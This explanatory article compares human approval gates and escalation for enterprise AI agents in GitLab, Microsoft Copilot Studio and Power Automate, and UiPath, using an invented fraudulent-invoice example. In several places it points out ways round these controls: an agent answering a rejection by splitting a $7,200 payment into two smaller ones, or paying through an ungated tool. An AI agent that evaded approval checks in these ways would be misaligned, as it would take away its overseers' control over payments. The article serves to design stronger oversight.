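# Approval gates and escalation in enterprise agent platforms

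## What an approval gate does

An approval gate is a point in an automated process where software holds an AI agent's proposed action until a person, or a rule standing in for a person, approves or rejects it. Companies place gates before actions that have effects outside the conversation with the agent, such as sending money, deleting records, releasing code, or writing to a customer. Companies required signatures on purchase orders long before they automated them, but an agent's proposal comes from a program whose next step nobody specified in advance.

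An agent is a program built around a large language model. The program gives the model a goal. The model chooses a step, the program carries it out and returns the result, and this cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer. An enterprise agent runs this cycle inside a company's systems, using an account with permissions there. Atlassian, which makes the work-tracking software Jira, sells one for help desks. According to Atlassian's *Execution modes in Request Resolver*, the agent drafts a plan for a request, such as one for access to an application, and then works through the steps in order.

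A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it produces a tool call, which is a request to run a named function in another system with specific arguments, such as `send_payment(supplier="Hartley Print", amount=7200, account="...4471")`. Other software reads the call and runs the function. The approval gate comes after the model produces the call and before the function runs. Gumloop's *Human in the loop*, a guide to one agent-building product, describes the usual form, in which the agent pauses at a tool that requires approval and an approval card appears.

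Companies hold some calls for approval because a model's choice can differ from one run to the next and because some actions can't be undone. Atlassian's *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira* requires sign-off for production changes, deletions and calls that incur costs, since mistakes there have serious consequences. The same guide warns against gating everything. When people are asked to approve work that doesn't need review, they start approving without reading, even when there is a real problem. Microsoft's *Design human-in-the-loop workflows*, which covers coding agents, lets agents read and search without approval but requires it for editing and execution.

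Approval happens before an action, while review happens after the agent has produced something, as when a colleague reads the code it wrote or an auditor checks a share of the cases it closed. Reviewing a payment that has already left the bank can find a mistake but cannot stop the payment. In a handoff, the agent stops working on all or part of a case and a person takes over because information is missing or the request falls outside the agent's remit. Atlassian calls this escalation, but in approval systems that word more often means passing an unanswered or difficult request to another person.

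Products mix up approval gates and handoffs. Request Resolver pauses at steps in which it has "low confidence", a label Atlassian applies both to irreversible actions, such as deleting files or sending external emails, and to steps the agent cannot complete because it lacks access to something, such as a calendar. The first kind of pause is an approval gate and the second is a handoff. The label also fits poorly with Atlassian's advice in its own guide that companies should define the triggers themselves and not rely on an agent to judge its confidence. That advice seems right for payments, because a model can misread an invoice with no sign of doubt.

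### One payment, from proposal to outcome

In an invented example, a company's agent handles supplier invoices and receives one for $7,200 from a printing firm the company has used for years. The agent matches it to a purchase order and produces a call to the payment function, with the amount and bank account from the invoice. The payment is now *proposed*. Company policy requires a finance manager to approve payments over $5,000, so the software checks the amount against the limit and delays the call. The payment is now *held*. The software then notifies the finance manager, and the approval request is *sent*.

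The manager is on leave, and after a day without an answer the system passes the request to her deputy. The deputy checks the invoice and finds that its account number differs from the one on file. A change of bank details is a common sign of invoice fraud, so the deputy rejects the payment and writes down why, and the payment function never runs.

The request could have ended in other ways. If the details had matched, the deputy would have *approved* it. She could also have *edited* it, replacing the new account number with the old one and releasing the corrected payment. If neither she nor the manager had answered, the request would eventually have *expired* without a decision. Approval also does not guarantee execution, since the bank's system may be down when the call goes out.

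A button's label may not make clear what the button does. In GitLab's *Flow Registry Framework v1*, the specification for building agent workflows on GitLab's software-development platform (in beta in July 2026), a person can approve, reject or modify a tool call. Choosing "modify" rejects the call and sends the person's comments back to the agent, which tries again. It does not change the call's arguments. A plain rejection also goes back to the agent, which then looks for an alternative. If the agent receives only a "no" to the $7,200 invoice payment, it could propose two payments of $3,600, and a limit that checks each call separately would hold neither.

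A company that sets up a gate has four questions to settle, and the invoice raises all of them.

1. Which actions stop? The rule that decides is the threshold, and it can look at an amount, a type of action or a risk level. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* (beta, June 2026) sorts tools by type, with reading allowed by default and writing and deleting held for approval. A rule of that kind gives a $72 payment and a $7,200 payment the same treatment, so the company's policy needs a rule that reads the amount. Defaults also deserve a check: the same document states elsewhere that a tool with no rule at any level runs without asking.
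2. Who receives the request? This is routing. The policy names a role, finance manager, and the system has to turn the role into a person who is at work that day.
3. What happens if nobody answers? A timeout sets how long the system waits, and a fallback sets what it does then: block the action, approve it, ask someone else or fail. In the example the fallback is escalation to the deputy.
4. What record survives? An audit trail should show the proposed payment, who decided, when and why, and what the software then did. Rejections belong in it as much as approvals, since the next invoice with the new account number may reach a different deputy. Retention counts too. GitLab deletes agent sessions automatically after 30 days, so a company that kept the deputy's reason only in the session would lose it within weeks.

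### What a yes/no button leaves out

Two buttons and a notification look like a complete gate. They would fail the invoice case in at least three places.

The action that runs has to be the one the person approved. Between the deputy's click and the payment, the agent may regenerate the call with a different amount or account. One remedy is to store the exact call, compute its hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes), and check the hash again just before execution. GitLab's *Duo should remember command/tool approvals*, a planning document for the company's Duo assistant, describes approvals tied to such hashes, so the user has to approve again if the call changes even slightly. GitLab's *UX Proposal*, a design for approvals by several people, applies the same principle to plans, so any edit clears all existing approvals.

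With strict matching, users who ran a series of similar commands got many nearly identical prompts. In June 2026, GitLab added an option to approve all uses of a tool that match a pattern for the rest of a session (GitLab, 2026). This is a standing approval, a single decision that also covers later actions. It suits a series of harmless commands, but for payments it would release invoices that nobody had looked at.

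Matching the call also helps little if the approver never saw the details that mattered. The approval card in GitLab's tool rules shows the tool's name, a description of the action, and the two buttons. A useful card for the invoice would need to show the amount, the account on the invoice, and the account on file side by side.

An approved action must also run only once. The deputy may click twice, or the software may retry a payment because the connection dropped after the bank accepted it but before the confirmation arrived. Some frameworks restart a whole step after a pause, which can repeat a tool call inside it. The usual protection is to give each held action its own identifier and have the receiving system refuse a second instruction with the same identifier. Gumloop's *Resolve approvals* shows the identifier half of this arrangement. Every pending request in a paused session has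 an identifier, and each answer refers to one. The first valid answer should also close the request. Otherwise the manager, back from leave, could open the old email and approve a payment that her deputy has already rejected.

Finally, the system needs saved state, a stored position from which a paused run can resume hours or days later. A run that exists only in a server's memory is lost when the server restarts, and a software update can restart the server while the manager who must approve the action is on leave. In Langflow's *Human-in-the-Loop*, which documents version 1.11 of a tool for building agent workflows, a pause creates a checkpoint. After the decision, the run continues from there without repeating completed steps.

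### Workflow platforms and code frameworks

How much of this a company has to build depends on what it buys. Workflow platforms include forms, queues, lists of approvers and notifications. ByteChef's *Human-in-the-Loop (Approval)* describes an approval step that an agent can call as a tool, with an inbox for pending requests, and suggests using it for refunds above a threshold. Elastic's *Human-in-the-loop workflows* describes a similar step, generally available since version 9.4 of the company's search and monitoring software. In Atlassian's Jira, an approval step keeps a work item in its current status until a named person approves or declines, and Jira records on the item who decided and when. Native approvals are available only on the Premium and Enterprise plans.

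Code frameworks, such as LangChain, the OpenAI Agents SDK and the Microsoft Agent Framework, are libraries for programmers who build their own agents. They supply a way to pause a run and resume it, and the developer writes the rest: the screen that shows the deputy both account numbers, the lookup that finds a deputy, the timeout that ends the wait and the database that stores the decision. Developers can add unusual rules without waiting for a vendor to offer them, such as holding every payment to an account that changed in the past month, whatever the amount. However, it is also easier to forget a necessary part, such as the timeout.

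### The gate GitLab lacked

GitLab sells a platform on which companies store, test and release software, and its Duo Agent Platform lets them build "flows", sequences of steps that agents carry out. GitLab's *Approval Human In The Loop Node (HITL)*, a public planning document, describes flows that "run continuously without interruption", with no way for users to pause one for approval before a critical action. The planners called this a barrier to sales to large companies and said three competing products, LangGraph, AutoGen and n8n, already had the feature.

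In GitLab's planned first version, the flow would notify one person, by default whoever had started it, through the to-do list or by email, and that person could approve, reject or modify. GitLab left most of what the invoice example requires for later: named approvers, groups in which any one member or every member must agree, a second approver for high-risk cases, a message to a manager if nobody responds within an hour, and timeouts. The default after a timeout would be to cancel, but the flow's author could choose to continue as if someone had approved.

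GitLab has since closed part of the gap. Release 19.2, on 16 July 2026, made custom flows generally available, including user-defined checkpoints for approval or feedback (GitLab, 2026). The September 2026 version of GitLab's *Custom flows* lists "Human Input" among the building blocks. Much still depends on the flow's author. According to GitLab's specification, the author must direct each of the three answers to a next step, and if the author forgets "modify", that answer silently takes the default route. The author must also switch on two display events, or the run waits for an answer to a question that does not appear in the session. The step's settings include neither a list of approvers nor a timeout. The separate *UX Proposal* has both, along with a minimum number of approvals, but GitLab presents it as a design, not a released feature.

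On 18 June 2026, GitLab released a second control in beta, which lets administrators set each tool to allow, ask or deny and logs an audit event for every approval decision. Previously, an agent with approval to work in a project could use any of its tools, including destructive ones. The June documentation applied the new rules to flows without exception, but the July version of GitLab's *Agent tool governance* excludes flows that run in CI/CD runners, the machines that build and test code automatically. Flows that users start from GitLab's web interface run on these machines, so they must rely on their own checkpoints.

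More recently, GitLab added an "auto mode" in which its command-line assistant uses tools without asking first, according to Releasebot's *Gitlab Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the notes for version 19.5 of 15 October. The mode is off by default, administrators can lock it off, and tools set to "deny" stay blocked.

Suppose the company ran its invoice agent as a GitLab flow with a checkpoint before the payment. Under the plan for the first version, the approval request would go to whoever started the flow, who might be a clerk in accounts rather than the finance manager. The step has no timeout setting, so the request would not move on to the deputy unless the company built that escalation itself.

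## Microsoft Copilot Studio and Power Automate: approval stages and unanswered requests

A company can use two Microsoft products to build an approval gate for an agent's payments. Power Automate runs flows, which are sequences of steps triggered by an event. For example, a new entry in a list can trigger a flow that sends emails, updates records or calls other systems. Copilot Studio is for building agents and has its own kind of flow, the agent flow, which runs independently or as a tool that an agent calls.

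With an agent flow, the approval gate is inside the tool the agent calls. For example, a flow named "Pay supplier" requests approval, waits for the answer and pays only after a yes. The agent still decides whether to call the flow. Microsoft explains that the builder adds flows to an agent as tools, with instructions on when to use them, and that the agent's orchestrator, which picks the next step, selects among them. The gate therefore holds only if the flow is the agent's only way to make payments. An agent that also has a direct payment tool could use it to pay without approval.

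Agent flows used to have two minutes to return a result to the agent, which is far too short for a finance manager to approve a request. Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Studio* lists under May 2026 that a flow can now respond asynchronously, so it can run past the two-minute limit and return its result when it finishes.

### Manual stages, AI stages and conditions

The approval step for agent flows is called "Run a multistage approval". It combines a series of decisions into one step, and the rest of the flow waits until the series ends as approved or rejected. Builders assemble the series from manual stages, AI stages and conditions, according to Microsoft's *Multistage and AI approvals in agent flows (preview)* (version of 30 March 2026).

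A manual stage sends the request to a list of people, and the builder chooses whether the first answer counts ("First to respond") or each person has to agree ("Everyone must approve"). The builder also writes a title and the details that approvers will see. Multistage approvals don't support file attachments, so the details matter more than usual. For example, to let an approver compare two bank accounts, the builder has to define inputs (text, numbers or yes/no values that the flow passes in) and put both account numbers in the details.

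A flow fails if the same person appears in two approval stages, which is a problem for a small finance department where one deputy covers for everybody. Microsoft warns in its list of known issues with approvals that guests who haven't accepted their invitation to the company's systems are dropped from the list of approvers. Suppose a company wants both its finance manager and an external accountant to approve large payments. If the accountant has overlooked the invitation, the finance manager's approval alone would be enough. The request fails with an error only if every approver on the list is such a guest.

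An AI stage uses a language model to make the decision. The builder writes instructions, adds documents, images or text, chooses a model and tests the stage on samples. The model then returns "approve" or "reject" with a rationale. According to Microsoft's FAQ on these approvals, the model can misread a poorly scanned document, can't ask a clarifying question, and may miss an expense that a colleague would find too high for the trip. A model instructed to match an invoice to its purchase order can't be expected to check the bank account unless the instructions mention it and the flow supplies the account number on file. Microsoft recommends that builders make sure requests for financial transactions reach a human stage. AI stages also use prepaid Copilot Credits, and the approval stalls if there aren't enough.

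A condition compares an input with a value and needs neither a person nor a model. Depending on the result, the request continues, jumps to another stage, or ends as approved or rejected.

When a company imports a flow into another environment, for instance from testing to production, it has to recreate the multistage approval by hand, including the threshold and the approvers. Nothing in the process guarantees that the production version matches the one the company tested.

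### The $5,000 expense

Microsoft's own example is an expense claim that can pass through four stages and one condition.

1. *AI expense screening.* A model checks the claim against the builder's instructions. If it rejects the claim, the process ends. If it approves, the claim moves on to the condition.
2. *The condition.* The flow compares the amount with 5,000. A greater amount goes to the manager. Any other amount ends the process as approved.
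3. *Manager approval.* A person approves or rejects, and a rejection ends the process.
4. *AI budget verification.* A model checks budget and compliance. Its approval sends the claim on to finance, and its rejection ends the process.
5. *Finance review.* Finance staff make their own assessment. If they approve, the flow starts the payment.

The condition sends only expenses greater than $5,000 to the manager, so an expense of exactly $5,000 is approved at that step. Microsoft's summary of the rule covers amounts above and below $5,000 but not $5,000 itself, although Microsoft advises builders in the same document to specify what happens at boundary values. A company whose policy covers "payments of $5,000 or more" would need a different comparison.

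Claims of $5,000 or less need only the model's approval. The manager and finance staff come after the condition, so they don't see these claims. That may be reasonable for a taxi receipt, but for a $4,900 claim it is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's recommendation of a human stage for financial transactions.

For larger claims, the budget check comes after the manager's review, and its rejection is final. The model can therefore reject a claim that the manager has approved, and finance never receives it. Microsoft writes that the routing settings of AI stages keep humans "always in control". A builder can use those settings to send an AI decision to a person, but with the settings in the example, a person makes the final decision only on claims that both models have passed.

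### When the model reaches no decision

An AI stage can also fail to decide, a result Microsoft labels "Analysis failed." In Microsoft's example, the instructions are to approve anything under $500 and reject anything over $300, so the rules conflict for a $400 expense. Missing information can also cause this result, and unreadable files make it more likely.

By default, a rejection ends the process, while a request without a decision continues to the next stage. This makes sense when the next stage is a person, who then decides what the model could not. In Microsoft's expense example, though, the screening is followed by a condition that checks whether the amount exceeds 5,000. A $400 claim that the model failed to assess would therefore end as approved, even though neither a person nor the model had approved it.

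This is an inference from the documentation, and Microsoft doesn't confirm it. "Next stage" might mean the manager's stage, skipping the condition, in which case there is no gap. That reading is less likely because Microsoft uses the same words for what follows an AI approval, and in the example an approved claim goes to the condition. The condition also seems unable to catch the problem by itself, because the left side of a comparison accepts only inputs, and Microsoft doesn't list the AI stage's decision among them. The rule was clearly meant to work differently, since its summary lets a small claim skip the manager only if the AI stage approves it.

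| Result of the AI screening | $5,000 or less | More than $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | Ends as approved, no human involved | Goes to the manager |
| Rejects | Ends as rejected, no human involved | Ends as rejected, no human involved |
| Reaches no decision | Probably ends as approved (inference) | Goes to the manager |

A builder can settle this in a few minutes by submitting the contradictory $400 claim to a test flow. If the claim is approved, the obvious fix is to add a manual stage for claims the model couldn't assess. Microsoft suggests writing a fallback into the instructions, such as rejecting any claim without an expense category. That works for gaps the builder has anticipated, but no person reviews the resulting rejections unless the builder also changes the default for rejections.

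### When nobody answers

According to Microsoft, a flow can wait up to 28 days for an answer to an approval request, and then it fails. The request stays in the approvals center, the page where users find their requests, with no flow waiting for the answer. Microsoft calls these requests abandoned approvals, and the requester or an administrator has to delete them by hand. A finance manager back from five weeks' leave could approve one and believe that the supplier will now be paid, even though the flow that would have made the payment has already failed.

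This fallback is at least safe for payments, because no money is sent if nobody answers the request. But the supplier still goes unpaid, and unless the builder has added a warning, the company may first learn of the missed payment from the supplier.

Microsoft gives other figures for the limit elsewhere. A Microsoft support article describes flows that time out after 28 days, then puts the enforced timeout at 29.5 days and adds that any flow still running after 30 days will fail. Jones (2026), in *Power Automate's 30-Day Run Limit*, a guide for the training company Collab365, quotes Microsoft's limits page, which he checked on 24 August 2026. The page sets a maximum of 30 days for a whole run, counted from its start and including pending approvals.

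The 30-day figure is the limit on the whole run, and the two lower figures apply to the wait for an answer within it. Microsoft doesn't explain why there are two. The 29.5 days might be a technical margin before the run ends, and the 28 days a rounder number for planning, but this is a guess. A builder does best to plan with 28 days and to allow for earlier steps, which use up part of the 30. If an earlier step takes five days, the approver has only 25 days to answer before the run reaches its limit.

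Multistage approvals build on standard ones, so the same limits presumably apply, and all the stages would share one run. If the manager took 20 days, finance would have at most ten left. Moving a stage into a child flow, a separate flow that the main one calls, doesn't help. As Jones points out, Microsoft documents no extension for a parent flow that waits for its child, and a longer delay setting can't override the limit.

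### Passing the request to a deputy

Power Automate can escalate an unanswered request, but the builder has to set up the escalation. The usual design uses two settings with a standard approval, the kind available in ordinary flows. The first is the approval action's timeout, which SPGuides, a tutorial site, locates in the step's general settings. It takes a duration in a standard notation, such as `PT5M` for five minutes or `P1D` for one day. The second is "Run after", which is set on the next step. Microsoft's *Error handling* lists its options as "Is successful", "Has timed out", "Is skipped" and "Has failed". A step normally runs only if the one before it succeeded, so an unanswered request stops the flow. A step set to "Has timed out" runs only when the approval times out, and it can send a new request to somebody else.

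SPGuides describes three uses for the same branch: adding another approval, sending the same request again, and approving automatically. Automatic approval is risky because a payment can go out without review while the manager is on holiday.

For the $7,200 invoice, the company sets the manager's approval to expire after one day and uses the "Has timed out" setting to send a second approval to the deputy. The deputy rejects the request with a comment explaining why, and the flow follows the rejection branch. The first request may still be open when the manager returns. If she approves it, this flow is unaffected because it has already passed that step, but the approvals center then shows both an approval and a rejection for the same invoice.

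Multistage approvals offer less help with absences. In July 2025, Microsoft said it expected to add reminders and delegation (handing a request to someone else). The March 2026 version describes neither. A builder could remove the need for a timeout by listing the manager and the deputy together under "First to respond". But the deputy could then approve payments even when the manager is at her desk, which the company's policy doesn't allow.

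Escalation can also make monitoring less reliable. On a Microsoft user forum, AndyTuke1 reported that a flow still appeared as failed after its timeout branch had worked as intended. Another user suggested ending the run with a step that forces the status "Succeeded", but AndyTuke1 had already ruled that out because a second flow was waiting for a return value. This is one user's experience, but it means that every successful escalation might look like a fault to anyone watching for failed runs, and people soon stop checking such alarms.

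If an approver answers by email, the card for the same request in Microsoft Teams doesn't update and can still show the request as open. Microsoft suggests turning off the default email so that only one version of the request exists.

### Two flows for longer waits

Some decisions take more than a month, such as a contract that needs a board meeting. For these, the builder can split the work between two flows. The first creates the request and ends, and Power Automate stores the request as a record in Dataverse, Microsoft's business database. The second starts when someone's answer arrives in that record, and it carries out the decision. The record holds the saved state, so no run has to wait for the answer and none can time out. This method predates Microsoft's agents. Microsoft's *Long-lived approvals and flows on Common Data Service*, an archived release note from when Power Automate was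 still called Microsoft Flow, describes it, and Microsoft's *Create and test an approval workflow with Power Automate* still recommends it.

In the single flow, the manager's late click on an abandoned request has no effect, but in this design any answer can start the second flow. If the company has escalated the invoice, the deputy has rejected it, and the manager then approves her own copy, the second flow would pay the invoice unless it first checks whether the case is closed. Microsoft prescribes the "Create an approval (v2)" action for this design, and the sender can cancel a request made with it, but somebody has to remember to do so or the builder has to find a way to automate it.

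Jones recommends keeping a separate business record for each case, with its current stage, status, due date and outcome. Before every payment or email, the flow looks up the record and stops if the case is already complete or cancelled, so a duplicate trigger can't cause a second payment. Short scheduled flows read the same records and send reminders. In his purchase example, a reminder goes out after two business days, and the request escalates after four and expires after seven. It then visibly has the status "Expired", and a process owner can restart it. Microsoft documents only the two-flow pattern; Jones presents these additions as Collab365's advice and says companies must test them in their own systems.

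Power Automate also lets a builder create a request and wait for its answer in two separate steps of one flow. If the answer arrives before the flow reaches the waiting step, the flow can get stuck there. This would do no damage if a deputy rejected the invoice within seconds, because the payment stays blocked, but if she approved it that quickly, the supplier may wait weeks for the money. Microsoft advises placing the two steps close together or changing the request's status in Dataverse before the wait begins. With the combined action, "Start and wait for an approval", the builder can't add other steps between creating the request and waiting for the answer.

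Loops can similarly leave a flow stuck. A builder might repeat a step until the request is "Approved", forgetting that it can also end as "Rejected" or "Canceled", in which case the loop never finishes.

### Where the decisions remain

People's decisions appear in the approvals center, under "History". Microsoft says an approver who took part in a completed multistage approval can open it there and see the decision and rationale from each earlier AI stage. In the expense example, finance staff would see the rationale from both models.

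The other place is a monitoring screen called "prompt builder activity". It lists each run of an AI prompt in an environment, with the text or document the model received and the decision it returned. For small expenses, this may be the only one of the two places that helps. A $4,900 claim that the model approved has no human approver, so nobody can open the approver's view of its rationale. An auditor who wants to check a year of automatic approvals would have to start from the activity screen.

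The run history is a separate record of whether a flow worked. Microsoft's July 2025 documentation describes a Dataverse table with one row per run, listing the start and end times, status, any error message and the flow's owner. The table has no field for the approver or their comment. A rejected payment and an approved one can both be recorded as successful runs, because the flow did what its builder intended in both cases.

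Rows in this table last 28 days by default. Administrators can shorten that to 14 or 7 days in the settings or switch the table off, and they can enter a longer period directly in the database if they have the storage. Inogic, a software vendor, still described 28 days as the default in July 2026. Rows may also be missing because storage is full, a user's flows ran too often, or a flow's owner lacks permission to read the table. Microsoft records many of these gaps in a second table, but not small losses from temporary faults, so the history may be incomplete even when there are no warnings. The history on the flow's own page in Power Automate doesn't have these gaps, and Jones, citing Microsoft's limits page, reports that it lasts 30 days.

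A flow that fails after four weeks without a response ends around when its history is due for deletion. Microsoft acknowledges that this makes timeouts difficult to trace.

If a company will need the deputy's reason next year, the flow should save it somewhere permanent. Later steps in the flow can use the approver's name, answer and comments. In Microsoft's tutorial on holiday requests, the flow copies the outcome and the manager's comments into a list whether the request is approved or rejected. For the invoice, the flow could add both account numbers and the deputy's reason to the supplier's file, where the next approver will find them.

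### Release status

Microsoft's statements conflict on whether multistage approvals are generally available. A customer notice reproduced by the IT company itelio dates the public preview to May 2025 and announces general availability for 15 October 2025. Yet the documentation of 30 March 2026 still labels all the capabilities as preview and warns that preview features aren't meant for production use. Microsoft's list of notable changes, which runs to May 2026, doesn't mention general availability either. A buyer should treat the capabilities as a preview until Microsoft says otherwise. According to another notice on itelio, Microsoft had planned to release AI stages on 28 October 2025, but postponed the release without giving a new date.

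Agent flows are now also called "workflows", according to a notice on itelio. In another notice on itelio, Microsoft announced a new designer for workflows, with general availability on 3 August 2026.

Copilot Studio also offers a "request for information", which pauses a flow until a person fills in a form. Microsoft contrasts it with approvals that allow only a yes or a no. The form can ask for text, numbers, dates, email addresses or yes/no answers, so a company could ask the deputy whether she has telephoned the supplier and whom she spoke to. The flow uses the first response and ignores later ones. Microsoft's *Request information from humans in the loop* also shows the answers going into an AI approval. A person then supplies the facts and a model makes the decision, so a human who takes part in the flow hasn't necessarily approved anything.

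Microsoft listed requests for information as a preview in November 2025. The January 2026 documentation no longer has the preview label, which suggests but does not confirm a general release. At that time, the forms were sent only through Outlook, to people inside the company's own Microsoft organization. Devaney, in *10 Things I Love About Copilot Studio Workflows*, says they also arrive in Teams.

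The newest control applies directly to the agent's tool calls. On 1 September 2026, Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Microsoft Copilot Studio* (2026) described a switch for each tool of each agent. When the switch is on, a call to that tool pauses, and a person sees what the agent intends to do and can approve it, approve it for the session, or deny it. The software enforces the pause regardless of the agent's instructions, so it would cover the direct payment tool that an approval inside a flow misses. The entry described the feature as available, but its status was "In development", with general availability planned for September, so the release is unconfirmed.

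Microsoft names payments as one use for the switch. According to the roadmap, the switch is on or off for a whole tool regardless of the amount, like GitLab's tool rules. "Approve for the session" is a standing approval, so it suits payments no better than GitLab's standing approval does. The request appears in the channel where the agent runs, such as a Teams chat, and the roadmap entry mentions no named approver or timeout. If an accounts clerk is chatting with the agent, the clerk may well be the one who sees the button. To bring in the finance manager or her deputy, the company would still have to build an approval into the flow.

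## UiPath: choosing who receives the request

UiPath sells software robots that follow fixed rules to carry out office routines, and a tool for building agents. When a UiPath agent needs a person, it creates a task in Action Center, an inbox where employees handle requests from robots and agents. UiPath calls this an "escalation", even though it is the first request and not a follow-up to an unanswered one. In Microsoft's approvals, a manual stage goes to a list of people chosen by the person who built it. UiPath's agents can also pick one person from a group for each request, or leave the choice to the language model.

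The builder first makes an action app, which is the form the approver will see. It has fields for the agent to fill in and buttons such as "Approve" and "Deny". According to UiPath's *Escalations* (version of 2 November 2026), the builder then writes a prompt describing when to ask, chooses how to assign the task, describes each field, and decides what the agent does after each answer. During a run, the model fills in the form, Action Center creates the task, and the agent stays suspended until the assigned person responds. Since 31 August 2026, a public preview called Quick Form has let builders define a simple form without making an app.

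The model infers each field's value from the field's description. If a field is described only as "bank details", the model has to pick an account number, so the account on the invoice and the one on file need separate fields. The deputy can't correct a number by typing over it, because agents don't support fields that show a value and return a changed one. To allow corrections, the builder has to add an empty field for them.

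Opening a task starts a job in the folder that runs the app. A later version of UiPath's *Escalations* (3 November 2026) warns that this folder needs robots or a suitable machine assigned to it. Without either, the approver presumably gets an error instead of a form.

### Prompts and guardrails

A builder can prompt the agent to get confirmation before it uses a certain tool, but whether the agent does so depends on the model. UiPath's *Creating agent escalations with Action apps* (5 May 2026) calls such requests "non-deterministic" because the agent uses its instructions to decide when to ask and what to ask about. If the model overlooks the instruction for one invoice in a thousand, the agent pays that invoice without approval.

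Prompt-triggered requests have another weakness. The model requests approval in one tool call and generates a separate payment call after the deputy has answered. UiPath describes no check that the amount and account in the payment call match those on the form.

A guardrail is a check that the builder attaches to a tool. Software runs it whenever the agent calls the tool, whatever the prompt contains. UiPath's *Custom guardrails* (7 April 2026) describes rules that read text, number or yes/no fields in a call, and four possible actions: log the call, remove fields from it, block it, or escalate it to a person. A guardrail on the payment tool could hold every call with an amount over 5,000 if UiPath offers a "greater than" operator. The builder should check this, because the operators UiPath lists for number fields are text operators such as "contains" and "starts with", followed by "etc."

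A guardrail acts only if the call meets all its rules. If the company puts "amount over 5,000" and "bank details changed" into one guardrail, a $4,000 payment to a new account goes through. Two guardrails with one rule each would hold it. The builder also chooses whether the check happens before or after the tool runs, and a payment needs to be checked before it is made.

"Escalate" fits the company's policy better than "Block", which UiPath's *Guardrails* (December 2025) recommends for agents that handle sensitive or business-critical data. Blocking would stop legitimate large payments too, and UiPath notes that blocking a tool can make the agent fail.

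If a company loses its licence for UiPath's ready-made guardrails, its agents skip those checks and keep running, according to *Out-of-the-box guardrails* (December 2025). The guardrails check for personal data and for prompt injection, which is text planted to manipulate a model. UiPath doesn't say whether the same happens with custom guardrails, so a company that relies on one for payments should find out before its contract changes.

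For consistent requests, UiPath recommends taking the approval out of the agent. The agent finishes by returning a proposed payment, and the surrounding workflow creates the task, waits for the answer and pays. This resembles the Microsoft design with the approval inside the payment tool, except that the agent has already finished when the workflow asks the person to decide.

Agents that chat with employees have a separate control. UiPath's agent release notes, *July 2026* (2026), announced confirmations that pause a tool so that the user can approve, reject or change the inputs before it runs. The user can correct the account number, but the request goes to whoever is in the conversation, as with Microsoft's switch for tool calls.

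### Six ways to assign the task

UiPath doesn't mention leave or calendars in its descriptions of the six assignment methods, so the last column of the table is inferred from their rules.

| Method | Who receives the task | If the finance manager is away |
|---|---|---|
| Named user | The same person every time | The task waits for her |
| Lightest workload | The group member with the fewest pending tasks | She can still receive it |
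| Whole group | All members, and any of them can claim it | A colleague can claim it |
| Rotation | Each member in turn | She still gets her share |
| Address or group name | An address or group that the builder enters or the system supplies | It reaches the deputy only if the address has changed |
| Inferred by the model | Whoever the model selects, following a prompt | It reaches the deputy only if the model selects him or her |

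The workload method can send requests to someone who is on holiday because she has the fewest pending tasks. Suppose three people share the approvals. Two have five and six pending tasks, and the third, the manager, cleared her inbox before leaving. If her colleagues' numbers stay the same, the next five requests go to her. After that, new requests go to her colleagues because of her backlog, but those five wait until somebody notices.

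Assigning the request to the whole group avoids this, but it gives the deputy the same standing authority as Microsoft's "First to respond" does, and no particular person has to act.

Specifying the recipient by address is the most practical way to handle a manager's leave. The address can come from an asset (a value stored centrally in UiPath) or from an input that the agent receives when it starts. A workflow could check the manager's calendar before starting the agent and supply the deputy's address if the manager is away. The company has to build that check, but the choice of recipient doesn't depend on a model.

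With the inferred method, the builder describes the right recipient, for example "the finance manager responsible for this supplier's country", and the model chooses one or more people for each case. UiPath then checks that they are in the company's user directory. This catches plausible addresses the model can produce for people who have left the company or never worked there, but it doesn't confirm that the person chosen is allowed to approve the payment. An accounts clerk without that authority would also pass the check, and a fraudulent invoice that names a real employee as its "approval contact" might influence the model's choice.

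If the model finds no valid recipient, Action Center creates the task without an assignee. UiPath prefers this to sending it to the wrong person, who might approve the invoice. But the task then waits until somebody opens the "Unassigned" tab and takes it. For guaranteed routing, UiPath recommends a fixed recipient or one supplied as an input.

On 24 July 2026, UiPath's main cloud service gained four of the methods for agents: workload, whole group, rotation and inference. UiPath's *August 2026* (2026) dates their release in Automation Cloud Dedicated, a separate edition, to 21 August. Existing agents keep their current recipients, so a company that wants a group to share the work has to change the setting.

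UiPath announced these methods for escalations but doesn't say whether guardrails can use them. For its ready-made guardrails, it lists a user, a group or an external address as possible recipients. A company that wants both a fixed threshold and rotation may therefore have to create the task in a workflow outside the agent. Workflows have had workload and group assignment since August 2025 and rotation since January 2026, according to UiPath's *Release notes* (2026).

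### When the timer expires

None of the assignment methods moves a task on if its recipient doesn't answer. For that, UiPath has a task timer, which can run from 15 minutes to 90 days. UiPath's *Configure task timer* (6 November 2026) lists four things it can do on expiry:

- "Alert Assignee" notifies the assigned person in Action Center or by email. If the task has no assignee, nobody gets a notification.
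- "Reassign" gives the task to another user or to a group, which can share the work by workload or rotation.
- "Unassign" removes the current assignee.
- "Auto Complete" completes the task.

"Auto Complete" is the risky choice for payments because UiPath doesn't specify which answer this option records. A workflow that pays whenever the task is complete, without checking for an approval, would pay an invoice that nobody had reviewed.

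The timer is a workflow step that needs the task's identifier, so it is easiest to use when a workflow creates the task. An agent's own escalation settings don't include a timer. If the agent creates the task, a second workflow would have to find the task and add the timer, and UiPath doesn't describe how to do this.

For the $7,200 invoice, the agent returns a proposed payment, and a workflow assigns an approval task to the finance manager with a one-day timer. When the timer expires, "Reassign" moves the task to the deputy, who compares the account numbers and rejects the payment. Because there is only one task, the manager doesn't return to an open copy of the request, as she might in Power Automate. But a reassigned task has no timer, so if the deputy were also away, it would wait indefinitely unless the company had built another step.

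A timer can also measure how long a task goes without an assignee. If nobody takes the task in time, the timer can only trigger "Reassign", which suits tasks the model found no recipient for. UiPath's *August 2026* (2026), the release notes for Action Center, explains that these timers still run but no longer appear on screen. An administrator may therefore see "No timer" on a task that could still be reassigned.

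UiPath labels a task "Due soon" once about 80% of its completion timer has passed, which is a little over 19 hours for a one-day timer. It plans to change this so that the label appears whenever 24 hours or less remain. A one-day request would then be "Due soon" from the start, and the label would no longer help the deputy decide which request to open first.

Approvers can answer some tasks directly in Outlook, but UiPath required a Microsoft 365 administrator to give consent by 26 August 2026. Until the administrator consents, approvers cannot receive or complete these requests in Outlook.

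### What a rejection does

For each button on the form, the builder chooses "Continue" or "End". "Continue" returns the answer and any other input to the agent, which resumes its work. "End" stops the agent as soon as the person selects that button.

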